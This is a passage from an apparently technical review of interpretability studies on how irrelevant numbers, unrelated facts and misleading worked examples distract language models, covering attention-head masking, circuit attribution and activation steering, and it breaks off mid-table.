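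Kukreja and colleagues divided each head's output *o* into a part *P* from the added text, or prefix, and a part *U* from everything else:

o = P + U

They applied this to twenty high-scoring heads in each model, after excluding the forty heads that contributed most to reading answers from helpful context. The table shows how these heads' support for the correct answer changed when a short irrelevant text was added:

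| Model | From the prefix (P) | From the subject | From the relation words | From the last position | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.01 | +0.02 | +0.05 | −0.12 | −0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.07 | −0.06 | +0.05 | −0.33 | −0.25 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.00 | −0.28 | −0.23 | −0.15 | −0.66 |
| GPT-2 XL | −0.04 | −1.08 | −1.41 | −0.37 | −2.95 |

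These are raw projections without the model's final rescaling, so they are comparable within a row but not with the logit changes above. (The totals include a small contribution from the token that marks the beginning of the text.)

The heads' support for "Berlin" disappeared from *U*, a change that Kukreja and colleagues describe as weaker contributions from the question. The prefix contributed almost nothing to this loss, so the heads do not lower "Berlin" by writing something from "Computers" that points away from it.

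That description fits Pythia-6.9B and GPT-2 XL best, where the heads drew less support from the subject and the relation words. In the other three models, most of the loss came from the last position, whose vector already combines everything that earlier layers wrote there. Attention to the question didn't always fall much. In Llama-3.1-8B, the prefix gained 9 percentage points of the heads' attention, of which 8 came from the beginning-of-text token and only one from the relation words.

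The same division shows where the heads' added support for distractor words comes from. The prefix supplied 94% of the increase in Qwen2.5-7B, but only 52% in Llama-3.1-8B and 32% in Mistral-7B. In Mistral-7B, more of the increase came from the question's relation words than from the prefix, so those words probably already carried some information from the distractor. Chughtai and colleagues warn of this problem in longer prompts, where models store information on intermediate tokens. Dividing by position therefore does not fully separate the distractor's influence from the question's.

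Much of the lost support also may not depend on the content of the irrelevant text. When Kukreja and colleagues compared irrelevant text with neutral filler of the same token length, the heads still promoted distractor words more after the irrelevant text. But much of the difference in support for the correct answer disappeared, because the filler weakened that support too. Huynh and colleagues got a different result with images. Five irrelevant images cut accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, while five black images of the same size cut it by 3.2.

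### What masking does to a head's output

Attention masking needs no run on the bare question. When the experimenters mask the prefix at the last position, the effect on a head's output follows from the attention weights:

1. Before masking, the weights on the prefix add up to *a*, and those on all other positions add up to 1 − *a*.
2. Masking sets the prefix weights to zero, which removes *P*.
3. The other weights must now sum to 1, so each is divided by 1 − *a*. Their contribution grows from *U* to *U* ÷ (1 − *a*).
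4. Subtracting the original output gives the change:

U ÷ (1 − a) − (P + U) = −P + (a ÷ (1 − a)) · U

If *a* is 0.4, masking removes *P* and adds about 0.67 × *U* (0.4 ÷ 0.6 = 0.67). Suppose the prefix part, *P*, adds 1.0 to "Computers" and nothing to "Berlin", while the rest, *U*, adds 0.6 to "Berlin". Masking removes the prefix's 1.0 from "Computers" and raises the head's contribution to "Berlin" from 0.6 to 1.0.

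The extra two thirds can be an exact correction. Adding a prefix to a softmax lowers all the other weights by the same factor, and masking reverses this. If the distractor affected the head only by taking some of its attention, masking would restore the head's output on the bare question. Masking can't reverse changes in the vectors that the head reads from the question or from the last position. If *U* favours a wrong answer, masking strengthens that too.

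Kukreja and colleagues tested the two changes separately and together on the same twenty heads. Removing *P* accounted for most of the fall in the distractor's logit. The effects on the correct answer were small in most models. With both changes, its log-probability rose by 0.006 in Llama-3.1-8B after short texts and fell by 0.022 after long ones. The largest gain was 0.277, in GPT-2 XL after long texts, which made the correct answer 32% more likely. In Mistral-7B, removing *P* alone slightly lowered the probability of the correct answer, and the gain came from strengthening *U*.

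### Results on four benchmarks

The experimenters then selected about ten heads per model, roughly 1% of the total, and masked them on longer tasks. GSM-DC and GSM-IC are mathematics problems with irrelevant quantities or sentences added. Each HotpotQA question requires two Wikipedia passages, and the experimenters added irrelevant ones. Each PubMedQA question is about a medical abstract, and they added unrelated abstracts. They chose the heads using factual questions and kept the same ones for every task. When they repeated the selection on other tasks, nine or ten of the ten heads were the same.

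The table gives the share of the lost accuracy that each intervention recovered, in percent:

| Benchmark | Ten heads masked | Twenty heads masked | Patch from the clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC | 57.3 | 28.8 | 96.7 |
| GSM-IC | 58.5 | 27.8 | 108.8 |
| HotpotQA | 48.5 | 29.5 | 85.5 |
| PubMedQA | 63.3 | 35.9 | 99.3 |
| Mean | 56.9 | 30.5 | 97.6 |

The twenty-head mask includes heads that also read answers from helpful context, which may be why it recovered less than the ten-head mask.

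The appendix gives lower figures for PubMedQA, 45.3% for ten heads and 17.7% for twenty. With these, the means would be about 52% and 26%. The GSM-IC row covers only two models. In Mistral-7B, the distractors cut accuracy from 66% to 38%, and masking ten heads raised it to 51%. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell from 64% to 47%, and masking raised it to 59%.

HotpotQA shows an odd pattern as the number of irrelevant passages grows. Each cell gives accuracy before and after masking ten heads, in percent:

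| Model | No irrelevant passages | Four | Six | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68 | 44 → 44 | 22 → 56 | 18 → 47 |
| Mistral-7B | 72 | 40 → 42 | 30 → 59 | 24 → 58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72 | 50 → 46 | 26 → 48 | 22 → 52 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 42 | 32 → 36 | 22 → 40 | 18 → 38 |

When the heads were masked, every model did better with six irrelevant passages than with four, which should not happen if the mask only blocked distraction. Sampling noise may explain some of the difference. The accuracies before masking are all even percentages, which suggests 50 questions per condition and a standard error of up to 7 points. Some accuracies after masking are odd percentages, so the masked runs probably used a different number of questions. The benchmark tables also don't compare masking the selected heads with masking ten random ones.

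The mechanism found on factual questions doesn't easily explain the benchmark gains. On those questions, masking ten heads in Llama-3.1-8B raised the correct answer's logit by only 0.009 after short irrelevant texts and 0.015 after long ones, less than 1% of the drop the texts had caused. Masking twenty heads raised it by about 0.15, yet recovered less accuracy on the benchmarks than masking ten. Small effects could add up over the many steps of a mathematics solution, but this is less likely to explain the gain on HotpotQA, where answers are usually a few words long. The mask may therefore improve benchmark accuracy in some way that the factual questions didn't reveal.

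The 97.6% figure for patching doesn't locate the damage in a particular component. At each step of the answer, the experimenters replaced the entire vector at the last position with the vector from a run without the distractor. In Llama-3.1-8B they did this at layer 30 of 32, when the model has nearly finished computing the next token, so one would expect a result close to the clean accuracy. Anyone who can make the clean run could also use its answer instead of patching.

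### The cost to helpful context

In a separate test on factual questions, Kukreja and colleagues masked the 14 to 17 intrusion heads per model that were not also among the top twenty retrieval heads, which read the answer from helpful context. The table shows the effect on the correct answer's logit:

| Model | Gain from helpful context, before masking | Masking with helpful context | Masking with short irrelevant text | Masking with long irrelevant text |
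|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.77 | −0.06 | +0.05 | +0.07 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.50 | −0.08 | 0.00 | +0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.96 | −0.23 | −0.11 | −0.03 |
| Pythia-6.9B | +0.69 | −0.11 | +0.16 | +0.09 |
| GPT-2 XL | +0.68 | −0.03 | +0.15 | +0.37 |

Masking removed between 5% and 24% of the benefit of helpful context, much less than restoring the middle layers did. But in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, this loss was about as large as the gain on irrelevant text, or larger. In Qwen2.5-7B, masking lowered the logit in every condition. Masking the twenty heads chosen with the stricter exclusion did less damage, lowering the correct answer's log-probability by at most 0.024 when the context was helpful.

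The experimenters also put helpful and irrelevant text in the same prompt, as a search system often would. When they masked all the added text for these twenty heads, the correct answer became less likely in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

The top twenty intrusion heads and the top twenty retrieval heads have three to six heads in common, while two unrelated sets of twenty would share about 0.4 on average in a model with 1,024 heads. Kukreja and colleagues describe the two kinds as largely distinct because the overlap is small, but a head that scores highly on one measure is still much more likely than average to score highly on the other. This is why the mask needs an exclusion step.

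The main evidence that intrusion heads differ from the entrainment heads found by switching heads off is their position in the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, 17 of the top twenty intrusion heads are in the last third of the layers, compared with three of the 36 entrainment heads for capitals. None of these 36 heads is among the top twenty intrusion heads, but this is weak evidence of a difference because seven are among the top 150, slightly more than the 5.3 expected by chance.

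### Using the mask in practice

Kukreja and colleagues call the ten-head mask deployable because it needs no run on the bare question, but it requires access to the model's internals and a set of heads chosen for that model. Someone must also specify which positions to mask, because the method can't determine which text is irrelevant. A search system can identify where its retrieved documents begin and end, but not which of them contain the answer. It would therefore have to mask them all, and doing so lowered the probability of the correct answer in three of five models.

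Hong, Son and colleagues (2026), in *EXCISE*, studied medical exam questions with one distracting sentence. In one question, a remark that the aunt's parrot has teardrop-shaped feathers led a model to choose "teardrop cells". When they stopped every head from reading a known distractor, the average accuracy of four models rose from 40.8% to 64.4%, close to their accuracy without the sentence. Deleting a sentence worked as well as blocking it, and is simpler if someone knows which text is irrelevant.

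Hong and colleagues also masked fixed sets of heads found by the entrainment searches. This raised accuracy to 58.8% when the added sentence pointed to a wrong option, but cut it from 78.5% to 32.9% when the sentence pointed to the correct one. With these heads masked, the models avoided whatever option the sentence suggested instead of ignoring the sentence. These were not intrusion heads, but if masking intrusion heads had the same effect, the benchmarks of Kukreja and colleagues would not reveal it, because none of them includes irrelevant text that points to the right answer.

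The benchmark results for the mask come from four base models of about 7 billion parameters, but most people use larger models with further training. Heads chosen for a base model may not suit its tuned version. In Llama-3.1-8B, the base and instruction-tuned versions share only six of their ten selected heads, and Kukreja and colleagues tested the tuned version on the benchmarks only with patching. They also used only patching on models of 32 to 72 billion parameters.

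Irrelevant text still distracts larger models that have had further training. Lee and colleagues found that a random document lowered the average score by 15.1% for gpt-oss-120b and by 25.3% for DeepSeek-R1-0528. It is still unknown whether a few late attention heads contribute to those losses.

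## Case studies of irrelevant numbers, category cues and misleading examples

Contextual entrainment raises the probability of words already in the prompt, but added text can also lead a model to an answer that the text doesn't contain. An irrelevant number can raise a model's estimate. A sentence about a Honda can make a model answer that a film's original language was Japanese, and examples of a false law of mechanics can make it calculate the wrong force. Copying a token can't produce these errors by itself, though it could be one step towards them. Researchers have traced all three effects inside models of 4 to 8 billion parameters.

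### Irrelevant numbers in multiple-choice questions

In psychology, anchoring is the pull of an arbitrary number, called an anchor, on a later estimate. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options, including the correct value, a low anchor, a high anchor and values in between. For one question, the correct answer is 27 days and the anchors are 15 and 49. A sentence about a slot machine, containing one of the anchors, comes before the question.

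Each anchored prompt has a matched control with the same slot-machine sentence, in which a string of Xs with the same number of tokens replaces the number. Comparing the two prompts therefore leaves out the effect of having an extra sentence. The model answers with a letter, and the margin *m* compares two letters:

m = ℓ(letter of the correct value) − ℓ(letter of the anchor)

Δm = m(anchored prompt) − m(control prompt)

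A negative Δm means that the number made its own option more competitive. The slot-machine sentence contains the number but not its letter, so the model has to connect the number with the matching option. The table shows the average change in margin and the average shift in the model's estimate, as a percentage of the range of the options:

| Model | Δm, low anchor | Δm, high anchor | Estimate, low anchor | Estimate, high anchor |
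|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | −1.28 | −2.29 | −11.2 | +13.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | −3.69 | −7.10 | −14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | −0.12 | −0.31 | −3.5 | +4.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | −0.78 | −1.41 | −6.3 | +2.3 |

The two measures don't always agree. With a high anchor, the tuned Llama's margin fell more than four times as much as the base model's, but its estimate moved about half as far. Across questions, the correlation between the two measures ranged from 0.18 for the tuned Llama with high anchors to 0.75 for the base Llama.

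The anchors' effect also depends on the number of options. Both anchors moved the tuned Qwen's estimate in the expected direction on 66% of the questions when there were nine options, but on only 2% when there were two. With two options, the high anchor lowered the average estimate by 42% of the range.

### Scoring components and connections

Owusu and colleagues used attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching, to find the parts of the model that contribute to this effect. Activation patching needs a separate run for every component, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains. Attribution patching instead estimates how much the change in a component's output between the two prompts affected the margin, by multiplying that change by the slope of the margin with respect to the output. A few runs are enough to score every component.

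The same calculation can score the connection from one component to another. Because the residual stream is a sum, an experimenter can change one head's contribution to a single later component's input and leave the other components' inputs unchanged. This can reveal effects that partly cancel in the head's overall score. For example, if a head lowers the margin by 1.0 through one later component and raises it by 0.8 through another, its overall score is only −0.2.

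An estimate based on a single slope can be inaccurate when the effect of a change is not proportional to the size of the change. A refinement called integrated gradients averages the slope over several points between the two prompts' input vectors.

The experimenters ranked the components or connections by score and kept the top fraction *k* as a circuit. They then ran the control prompt with the circuit's values intact and replaced all other values with those from the anchored run. Faithfulness is the share of the difference in margin that the circuit preserves:

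faithfulness = (m with circuit kept − m with nothing kept) ÷ (m with everything kept − m with nothing kept)

They repeated this for circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the model and used the area under the resulting curve as an overall score:

| What the method scores | Single slope | Averaged slope |
|---|---|---|
| Components | 0.361–0.671 | 0.602–0.714 |
| Connections | 0.840–0.958 | 0.915–0.971 |

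Connections did better than components in every model and with both anchors. Earlier work found the same on other tasks, so this advantage isn't limited to anchoring.

The high scores for connections are weak evidence that small circuits are faithful. Circuits with up to 5% of the connections can contribute at most 0.05 to the area, while those with more than half can contribute up to 0.5. Random connections score about 0.25, because a circuit containing the whole model is always fully faithful. In the tuned Llama with a low anchor, the overall score was 0.915, but the top 5% of connections preserved only 40.8% of the difference in margin.

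### Transfer between anchors and between model versions

At 5% of the connections, the low-anchor and high-anchor circuits of the same model share 66–71% of their connections. Two random circuits of this size would share about 5%. The base and tuned versions of a model share almost as many (64–66%), but their circuits are less interchangeable. The table gives the faithfulness of 5% circuits, where a value above 1 means that the circuit overshot the control margin:

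| Model and anchor tested | Its own circuit | Circuit for the opposite anchor | Circuit from the other version of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen base, low | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.291 |
| Qwen tuned, low | 0.890 | 1.743 | 1.863 |
| Llama base, low | 0.678 | 0.689 | 0.405 |
| Llama tuned, low | 0.408 | 0.807 | 0.166 |
| Qwen base, high | 0.998 | 0.991 | 1.103 |
| Qwen tuned, high | 1.066 | 0.461 | 0.875 |
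| Llama base, high | 0.856 | 0.874 | 1.000 |
| Llama tuned, high | 0.864 | 0.641 | 0.571 |

The largest failure is in the first row, where the tuned Qwen's low-anchor circuit preserved only 29.1% of the low-anchor effect in the base model. Owusu and colleagues take such results as evidence that instruction tuning changes which connections matter most. But the tuned Qwen's high-anchor circuit preserved 77.7% of the same effect. In the tuned Llama, the high-anchor circuit preserved twice as much of the low-anchor effect as the low-anchor circuit did. Some of the variation therefore probably comes from the ranking of connections rather than from real differences between the models.

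About 18–31% of the connections in the 5% circuits link an attention head with an MLP, compared with 4–5% of all possible connections. The searches for entrainment heads could switch off only heads, so they would have missed an MLP's part in such a pathway.

### Is anchoring an effect of the early layers?

In Llama, the highest-scoring connections begin mostly in the first half of the layers, while in Qwen they begin in the middle and later layers. Low and high anchors gave almost the same profile within each model.

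Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* that anchoring acts in shallow layers. They traced ten questions through the tuned Llama-3.1-8B. Six asked whether the answer was higher or lower than a given number before asking for an estimate. The other four put an unrelated number before the question, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about a pelican's weight.

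The experimenters added noise to the input vectors of selected tokens, including the anchor. They then restored the original activation at one token and layer at a time and measured how far the model's predictions returned to normal. Restoring the anchor's tokens helped mainly in the layers before the middle of the model, and it generally helped less than restoring the subject of the question.

This fits the Llama result of Owusu and colleagues but not their Qwen result. The two methods also locate different parts of the process. Once attention has moved information about the number to later positions, restoring the number's own tokens has little effect, even if later layers still use that information. The tracing experiment therefore shows where the model reads the anchor, but the anchor may affect the answer in later layers.

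Huang and colleagues also tested ways to reduce anchoring. They counted a question as affected by an irrelevant number if the answers with and without it differed significantly and by more than 20% on average. This criterion doesn't require the answer to move towards the number. With 40 questions, the percentages affected were:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | Qwen2.5-7B, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0 | 35.0 |
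| Asking the model to think carefully | 34.3 | 37.5 |
| Adding background knowledge | 62.2 | 42.5 |
| Asking the model to revise its answer | 41.0 | 37.5 |
| Fine-tuning on unbiased answers | 25.0 | 27.5 |
| Contrasting the last layer with an earlier one | 38.9 | 35.0 |
| Setting criteria before answering | 33.3 | 50.0 |

Only fine-tuning lowered the percentage in both models, a difference of one to three questions. Setting criteria first did help when the anchor was part of a higher-or-lower question, lowering the percentage affected from 38.3% to 19.0% in Llama and from 43.3% to 34.5% in Qwen. Larger models were less sensitive to irrelevant numbers. The percentage affected was 12.8% for GPT-4o, 15.0% for DeepSeek-R1 and 5.0% for Qwen3-235B when it reasoned before answering.

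### Category cues and the Honda example

Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Chameleons*, put an unrelated fact before each question and examined the wrong answers. Llama-3-8B completes "The original language of A Secret was" with "French". When "Honda Civic, produced by Honda" comes first, it answers "Japanese", a word that isn't in the prompt.

They explain this in two steps. The question sets the category of the answer, here a language. The model then combines that category with a property of something in the prompt, so the Honda's country of origin leads to "Japanese". The irrelevant context therefore usually changes which member of the category the model picks, but not the category itself.

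The experiment covered 39 relations and about 106 million prompts. Adding a fact lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy only from 47.2% to 43.1%, but changed 38.3% of its answers. Many answers changed from one error to another, and 7.4% of all answers changed from wrong to right.

To isolate the context's influence, the experimenters selected candidates that ranked in the top three with the added fact but outside the top ten without it. Of the 500 they examined by hand, 71.0% belonged to the right category and reflected an identifiable property of the context. These candidates were about as common in Llama-3-70B as in the 8-billion-parameter model.

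The logit lens showed the category before the answer itself. For another question with the Honda sentence, "languages" was among the leading candidates from layer 16 to layer 23. "English" then led until the last layer's MLP, after which "Japanese" ranked first. Adding irrelevant context barely changed the logits of the category words, which supports the view that the category comes from the question.

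The experimenters then used noise and restoration to trace information from the question and the context separately. Information from the question began reaching the last position at about layer 8, and information from the context at about layer 17. Both routes were present whichever answer won. In the cases where the answer suggested by the context won, it overtook the one suggested by the question by layer 24 on average.

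To test the later stage, they stopped the last position from attending to the context in layers 17 and 24. They used 1,000 prompts on which the context's candidate had won but the question's candidate was also in the top three. The table gives average probabilities in percent:

| Where the context was blocked | Context's candidate | Question's candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 25.5 | 8.6 |
| Layers 17 and 24 | 13.1 | 14.8 |
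| Two random lower layers | 20.9 | 8.9 |
| Two random higher layers | 21.1 | 12.6 |

Blocking layers 17 and 24 changed the answer to one suggested by the question in 465 of the 1,000 cases. Blocking slightly different layers did the same for 437 answers in Mistral-7B and 470 in Pythia-6.9B. An answer suggested by the question can also be wrong, so these figures don't measure recovered accuracy. Blocking two random higher layers gave about two thirds of the gain for the answer suggested by the question, so this gain is not very specific to layers 17 and 24.

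The reverse test gave weaker evidence. The experimenters blocked the question instead, in 1,000 cases where the model had answered with the question's candidate, and 225 of the answers changed to one suggested by the context. The average probability of the question's candidate fell from 35.2% to 26.8%, but blocking two random lower layers lowered it further, to 25.7%.

Copying may also contribute to these results. After a sentence that gives someone's mother tongue as French, a model tends to answer "French" to a question about a film's language. Cheng and colleagues describe this as a special case but don't separate it from cases like the Honda example in their layer experiments. They also blocked whole layers, so the results don't show which attention heads carry the context's property to the answer.

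### Worked examples of a false rule

In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models apply a false rule that their prompt illustrates with examples. One prompt presents a user's theory that force equals mass times final velocity divided by time, followed by three worked examples. It then asks for the actual average net force on a 4-kilogram object that accelerates from 12 to 18 metres per second in 3 seconds. The correct answer is 8 newtons, but the false rule gives 24.

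This is counterfactual context about the subject of the question, not distractor context. The model has to calculate the wrong answer, 24, because that number isn't in the prompt.

The benchmark has 700 false rules, which the experimenters call theory families, with five questions for each. The table gives the results for six leading models of mid-2026, in percent. The last column leaves out answers that matched neither the correct value nor the false rule:

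| Model | Correct answer | False rule's answer | Correct, out of these two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49.6 | 40.4 | 55.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 40.3 | 49.7 | 44.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 39.2 | 53.2 | 42.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 37.4 | 54.5 | 40.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 33.4 | 56.5 | 37.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.9 | 81.9 | 13.6 |

The automatic scoring may slightly understate how often models were right. The experimenters checked 100 responses that mentioned both answers. The program's scores matched a human reader's for all 43 responses that gave the false rule's answer as final, but for only 47 of the 54 that gave the correct one.

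In the Qwen3 base models, removing the worked examples raised the figure in the last column by an average of 29.8 percentage points, compared with 7.5 for removing the statement of the theory. Larger models were no less affected by the false rule. The figure was between 27.5% and 27.7% at 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and 24.1% at 14 billion.

Training models to recognize when a rule applies helped some of them. Li and colleagues trained models on pairs of prompts in which the examples either did or did not apply to the question. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy in choosing between the two answers rose from 20.5% to 43.3%, and accuracy on an ordinary test of learning from examples rose from 64.3% to 69.3%. In Qwen3-4B, the training improved ordinary learning from examples but not the choice between the two answers.

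### Searching for the neurons behind the false answer

In the same study, the experimenters looked for the cause in the MLPs of the base version of Qwen3-4B. A neuron is a value inside an MLP that detects a pattern and writes a fixed vector into the residual stream. The experimenters compared each full prompt with the same prompt without the worked examples, at the point where the correct and false answers first differ. They used 486 theory families to select neurons and kept another 209 families for testing.

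For each neuron, they calculated three quantities:

- **S**, the average change in activation when the examples were added, divided by the standard deviation of that change.
- **C**, the share of families in which the activation changed in the more common direction, which had to be at least 0.60.
- **O**, the average direct effect of the change on the margin between the correct and false answers. It had to be negative, which means that the neuron favoured the false answer.

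They ranked the neurons by |O| × S × C. The top-ranked neuron is in layer 34 of a model with layers numbered 0 to 35. It had an O of −1.03, but an S of only 0.14 and a C of 0.605. Its activation therefore changed in the same direction in barely enough families for the neuron to qualify, and its average effect may depend heavily on a few large changes.

For the causal test, the experimenters gave the selected neurons their activations from the prompt without examples. They also patched five random sets for each number of neurons, drawn from the same layers and roughly matched on the size of S. The table shows the average gain in the margin:

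| Neurons replaced | Selected neurons | Range of the random sets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | +0.024 | −0.005 to +0.006 |
| 20 | +0.047 | +0.001 to +0.012 |
| 50 | +0.069 | −0.020 to +0.011 |

The gain for 20 neurons has a standard error of 0.035, so it is not clearly different from zero. If the standard error for 50 neurons is similar, the gain for 50 is about two standard errors above zero. Even that gain would raise the odds of the correct answer's token over the false one by only 7%.

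The selected neurons did better than the random ones partly because the experimenters chose them for their direct effect on these two answers and did not match the random sets on that property. The results are consistent with a small contribution from the late MLPs, but they don't show what causes most of the preference for the false rule. Attention heads are one possible cause, since the false induction heads in GPT-J had a much larger effect on answers after wrongly labelled examples.

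### Differences in depth and method

The three lines of work found different components at different depths:

| | Irrelevant numbers | Category cues | False rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Owusu and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
| Components tested | Connections among heads and MLPs | All attention from the last position in two layers | Sets of 5 to 50 MLP neurons |
| Main depth | First half in Llama, middle to late in Qwen | Layers 17 to 24 of 32 in Llama | Last three of 36 layers in Qwen3-4B |
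| Transfer | Strong between low and high anchors, uneven between base and tuned models | Similar depth and effect in three models | Small effect on new false rules |

These differences could come from a single pathway rather than three separate circuits. The pathway could process the distractor in early layers, carry its influence to the last position in the middle layers and change the answer near the end, with each method detecting a different stage.

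The method also limits what a search can find. Li and colleagues looked for neurons only in the last third of the layers, because direct effects on the output are easier to interpret there. The logit lens also favours late layers, because it detects an answer only once the residual stream points towards the answer's token. Using the logit lens, *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) found that a model's preference between a remembered answer and one from the prompt becomes readable mainly in late layers. The components that produce this preference could be much earlier.

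Even with the same model and task, the circuit depends on how the researcher defines and scores it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) attributes the variation partly to the choice of components or connections, the rule for selecting them and the measure of faithfulness. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), researchers changed two settings of the connection-scoring method that Owusu and colleagues used: how it combines scores across examples and which replacement values it uses. On a task about comparing numbers, the new circuit's overlap with a reference circuit was 0.086, measured as shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit. By the same measure, the low-anchor and high-anchor circuits overlap by 0.49–0.55. Although the tasks and models differ, changing the settings can apparently alter a circuit more than changing the anchor does.

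The choice of output measure also affects the result. A circuit for the margin between two answer letters leaves out changes in the other seven options. A measure of the whole distribution, such as the one Huang and colleagues used, includes changes unrelated to the anchor. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) instead attributes the effect to separate fields of the prompt, which can show that the anchor matters but not which model components are involved.

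The evidence is therefore too weak to show that one circuit underlies all distraction, but it does not rule out circuits with shared parts. The shared entrainment heads transfer across different kinds of factual question, but none of the three studies in this section tested whether removing them also reduces anchoring, answers like "Japanese", or the use of a false rule. Running all these tests on Llama-3.1-8B with one method and one measure of the margin would answer the question much better than comparing the published circuits.

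## Steering experiments: directions that make a model follow or ignore context

Researchers can use activation steering to change a model's answers without identifying the heads or neurons that produce them. They have mostly used it to control whether a model answers from its prompt or from facts stored in its weights during training. Few studies have used it to change how irrelevant context affects the answers.

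### Building a direction

The usual method compares two sets of prompts, A and B. The experimenter records the residual stream *h* at the last position in one layer and subtracts one average from the other:

d = mean of h over A − mean of h over B

To steer the model, the experimenter adds a multiple of this direction in the same layer:

h′ = h + α · d

A positive α pushes the model towards its behaviour on A, and a negative α towards its behaviour on B. At α = 1, the push is as large as the average difference between the two sets. At α = 4, it is four times as large, which may take the activations outside the range that ordinary prompts produce.

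The direction captures everything that differs between the two sets of prompts. In *ContextFocus*, Anand, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) compared prompts containing only a question with prompts that also contained a passage and an instruction to rely on the context. They also built separate directions for the passage and the instruction. Without steering, 55.5% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies gave the passage's answer when that answer contradicted the model's memory. Steering raised this to 67.0% with the passage direction, 64.0% with the instruction direction and 75.4% with the combined direction.

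A large enough push in any direction can change an answer, so experiments often compare *d* with a random vector of the same length. It is easy to find a direction that has a larger effect than this control. The residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, so the cosine between a random direction and any given one is typically about 1/64. If the effect is roughly proportional to that cosine, a random push has about 1/64 of the effect of an equally long push in the best direction. A larger effect from *d* therefore shows that the choice of direction matters, but not that *d* represents what its name suggests.

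### Raising attention to relevant text

In *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, Zhu and colleagues (2025) applied steering to distraction in long prompts. They identified "contextual heads", attention heads that control how the model distributes its attention over the prompt. They concluded that the model gets distracted when these heads give too little attention to the relevant text.

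They steered the queries and keys of these heads instead of the residual stream, and found the directions by gradient descent instead of subtracting averages. Adding a direction *d* to a head's query changes its score for position *p* as follows:

(q + α · d) · kₚ = q · kₚ + α · (d · kₚ)

Positions whose keys align with *d* gain attention, so nobody has to mark the relevant passage. In the best case, accuracy rose from 59.4% to 67.1%. Steering too strongly hurt performance. Results on HELMET, a collection of long-context tasks, were mixed.

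The added attention came from the attention sink, not from the irrelevant text. The sink is a position, usually the first token, where heads place attention they don't use elsewhere. Suppose a head gives 70% of its attention to the sink, 20% to irrelevant text and 10% to relevant text. Moving ten percentage points from the sink to the relevant text doubles the weight on the relevant text but leaves the irrelevant text at 20%. The head can then support the correct answer more strongly while copying from the irrelevant text as much as before.

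This explanation is compatible with contextual entrainment. The margin can shrink because the distractor's logit rises, the correct token's logit falls, or both, and more attention to relevant text mainly counters the fall in the correct token's logit. The explanation also fits the intrusion heads, some of which draw less support from the question when irrelevant text is present. Five of the top 20 contextual heads are also retrieval heads, which copy answers from the prompt, so the two accounts share components. But Zhu and colleagues' explanation concerns prompts in which some passage contains the answer. When the prompt contains only a sentence about computers and a question about Germany, the only relevant text is the question.

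Other work links better use of context to attention. In *Model Tells Itself Where to Attend*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) had the model pick out the key information in its prompt, then raised the attention scores there. This improved the instruction-tuned Llama-3-70B's results on questions with a supporting text by an average of 7.95%. In *Understanding and Leveraging the Expert Specialization of Context Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Bai, Tong and colleagues studied models that send each token through a few of many specialised sub-networks, called experts. The experts that best kept answers faithful to the context progressively increased attention to relevant text.

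### Heads for context and heads for memory

Most other steering research uses counterfactual context about the subject of the question, so that the prompt and the model's memory support different answers. This research began with individual attention heads. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, used prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome" followed by a question about France's capital. They identified "context heads", which retrieve "Rome" from the prompt, and "memory heads", which recall "Paris".

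In eight models of up to 13 billion parameters, removing context heads raised the average share of answers drawn from memory from 49.7% to 93.7%. Removing memory heads raised the average share drawn from the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%.

However, a model may copy an answer from the prompt even when that answer matches its memory. When the prompt contained both the true and the false statement, GPT-2 XL gave the true answer 97.6% of the time. Blocking attention to different parts of the prompt indicated that the model was copying this answer from the true statement instead of recalling it.

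Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, found that attention heads divided their roles differently. They gave GPT-2 Small prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", and it preferred the false answer in 96% of cases. The most active heads all attended to "Google", including those that favoured "Apple", which mainly lowered the logit of "Google" rather than raising that of "Apple". *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) reproduced this specialisation in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-6.9B.

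These heads may suppress copying whether or not the copied answer is false. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) suggests this about one of them, the GPT-2 Small head whose copy suppression McDougall and colleagues had analysed. If this is right, strengthening that head would also lower the score of a correct answer copied from helpful context.

The role of a head also depends on the prompt. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, compared a single false sentence with a coherent paragraph supporting the same kind of false claim. They ranked heads in a Gemma model by how much removing each one raised the probability of the false answer after a single sentence. The table shows the changes for the top four:

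| Head (layer, number) | After a false sentence | After a false paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
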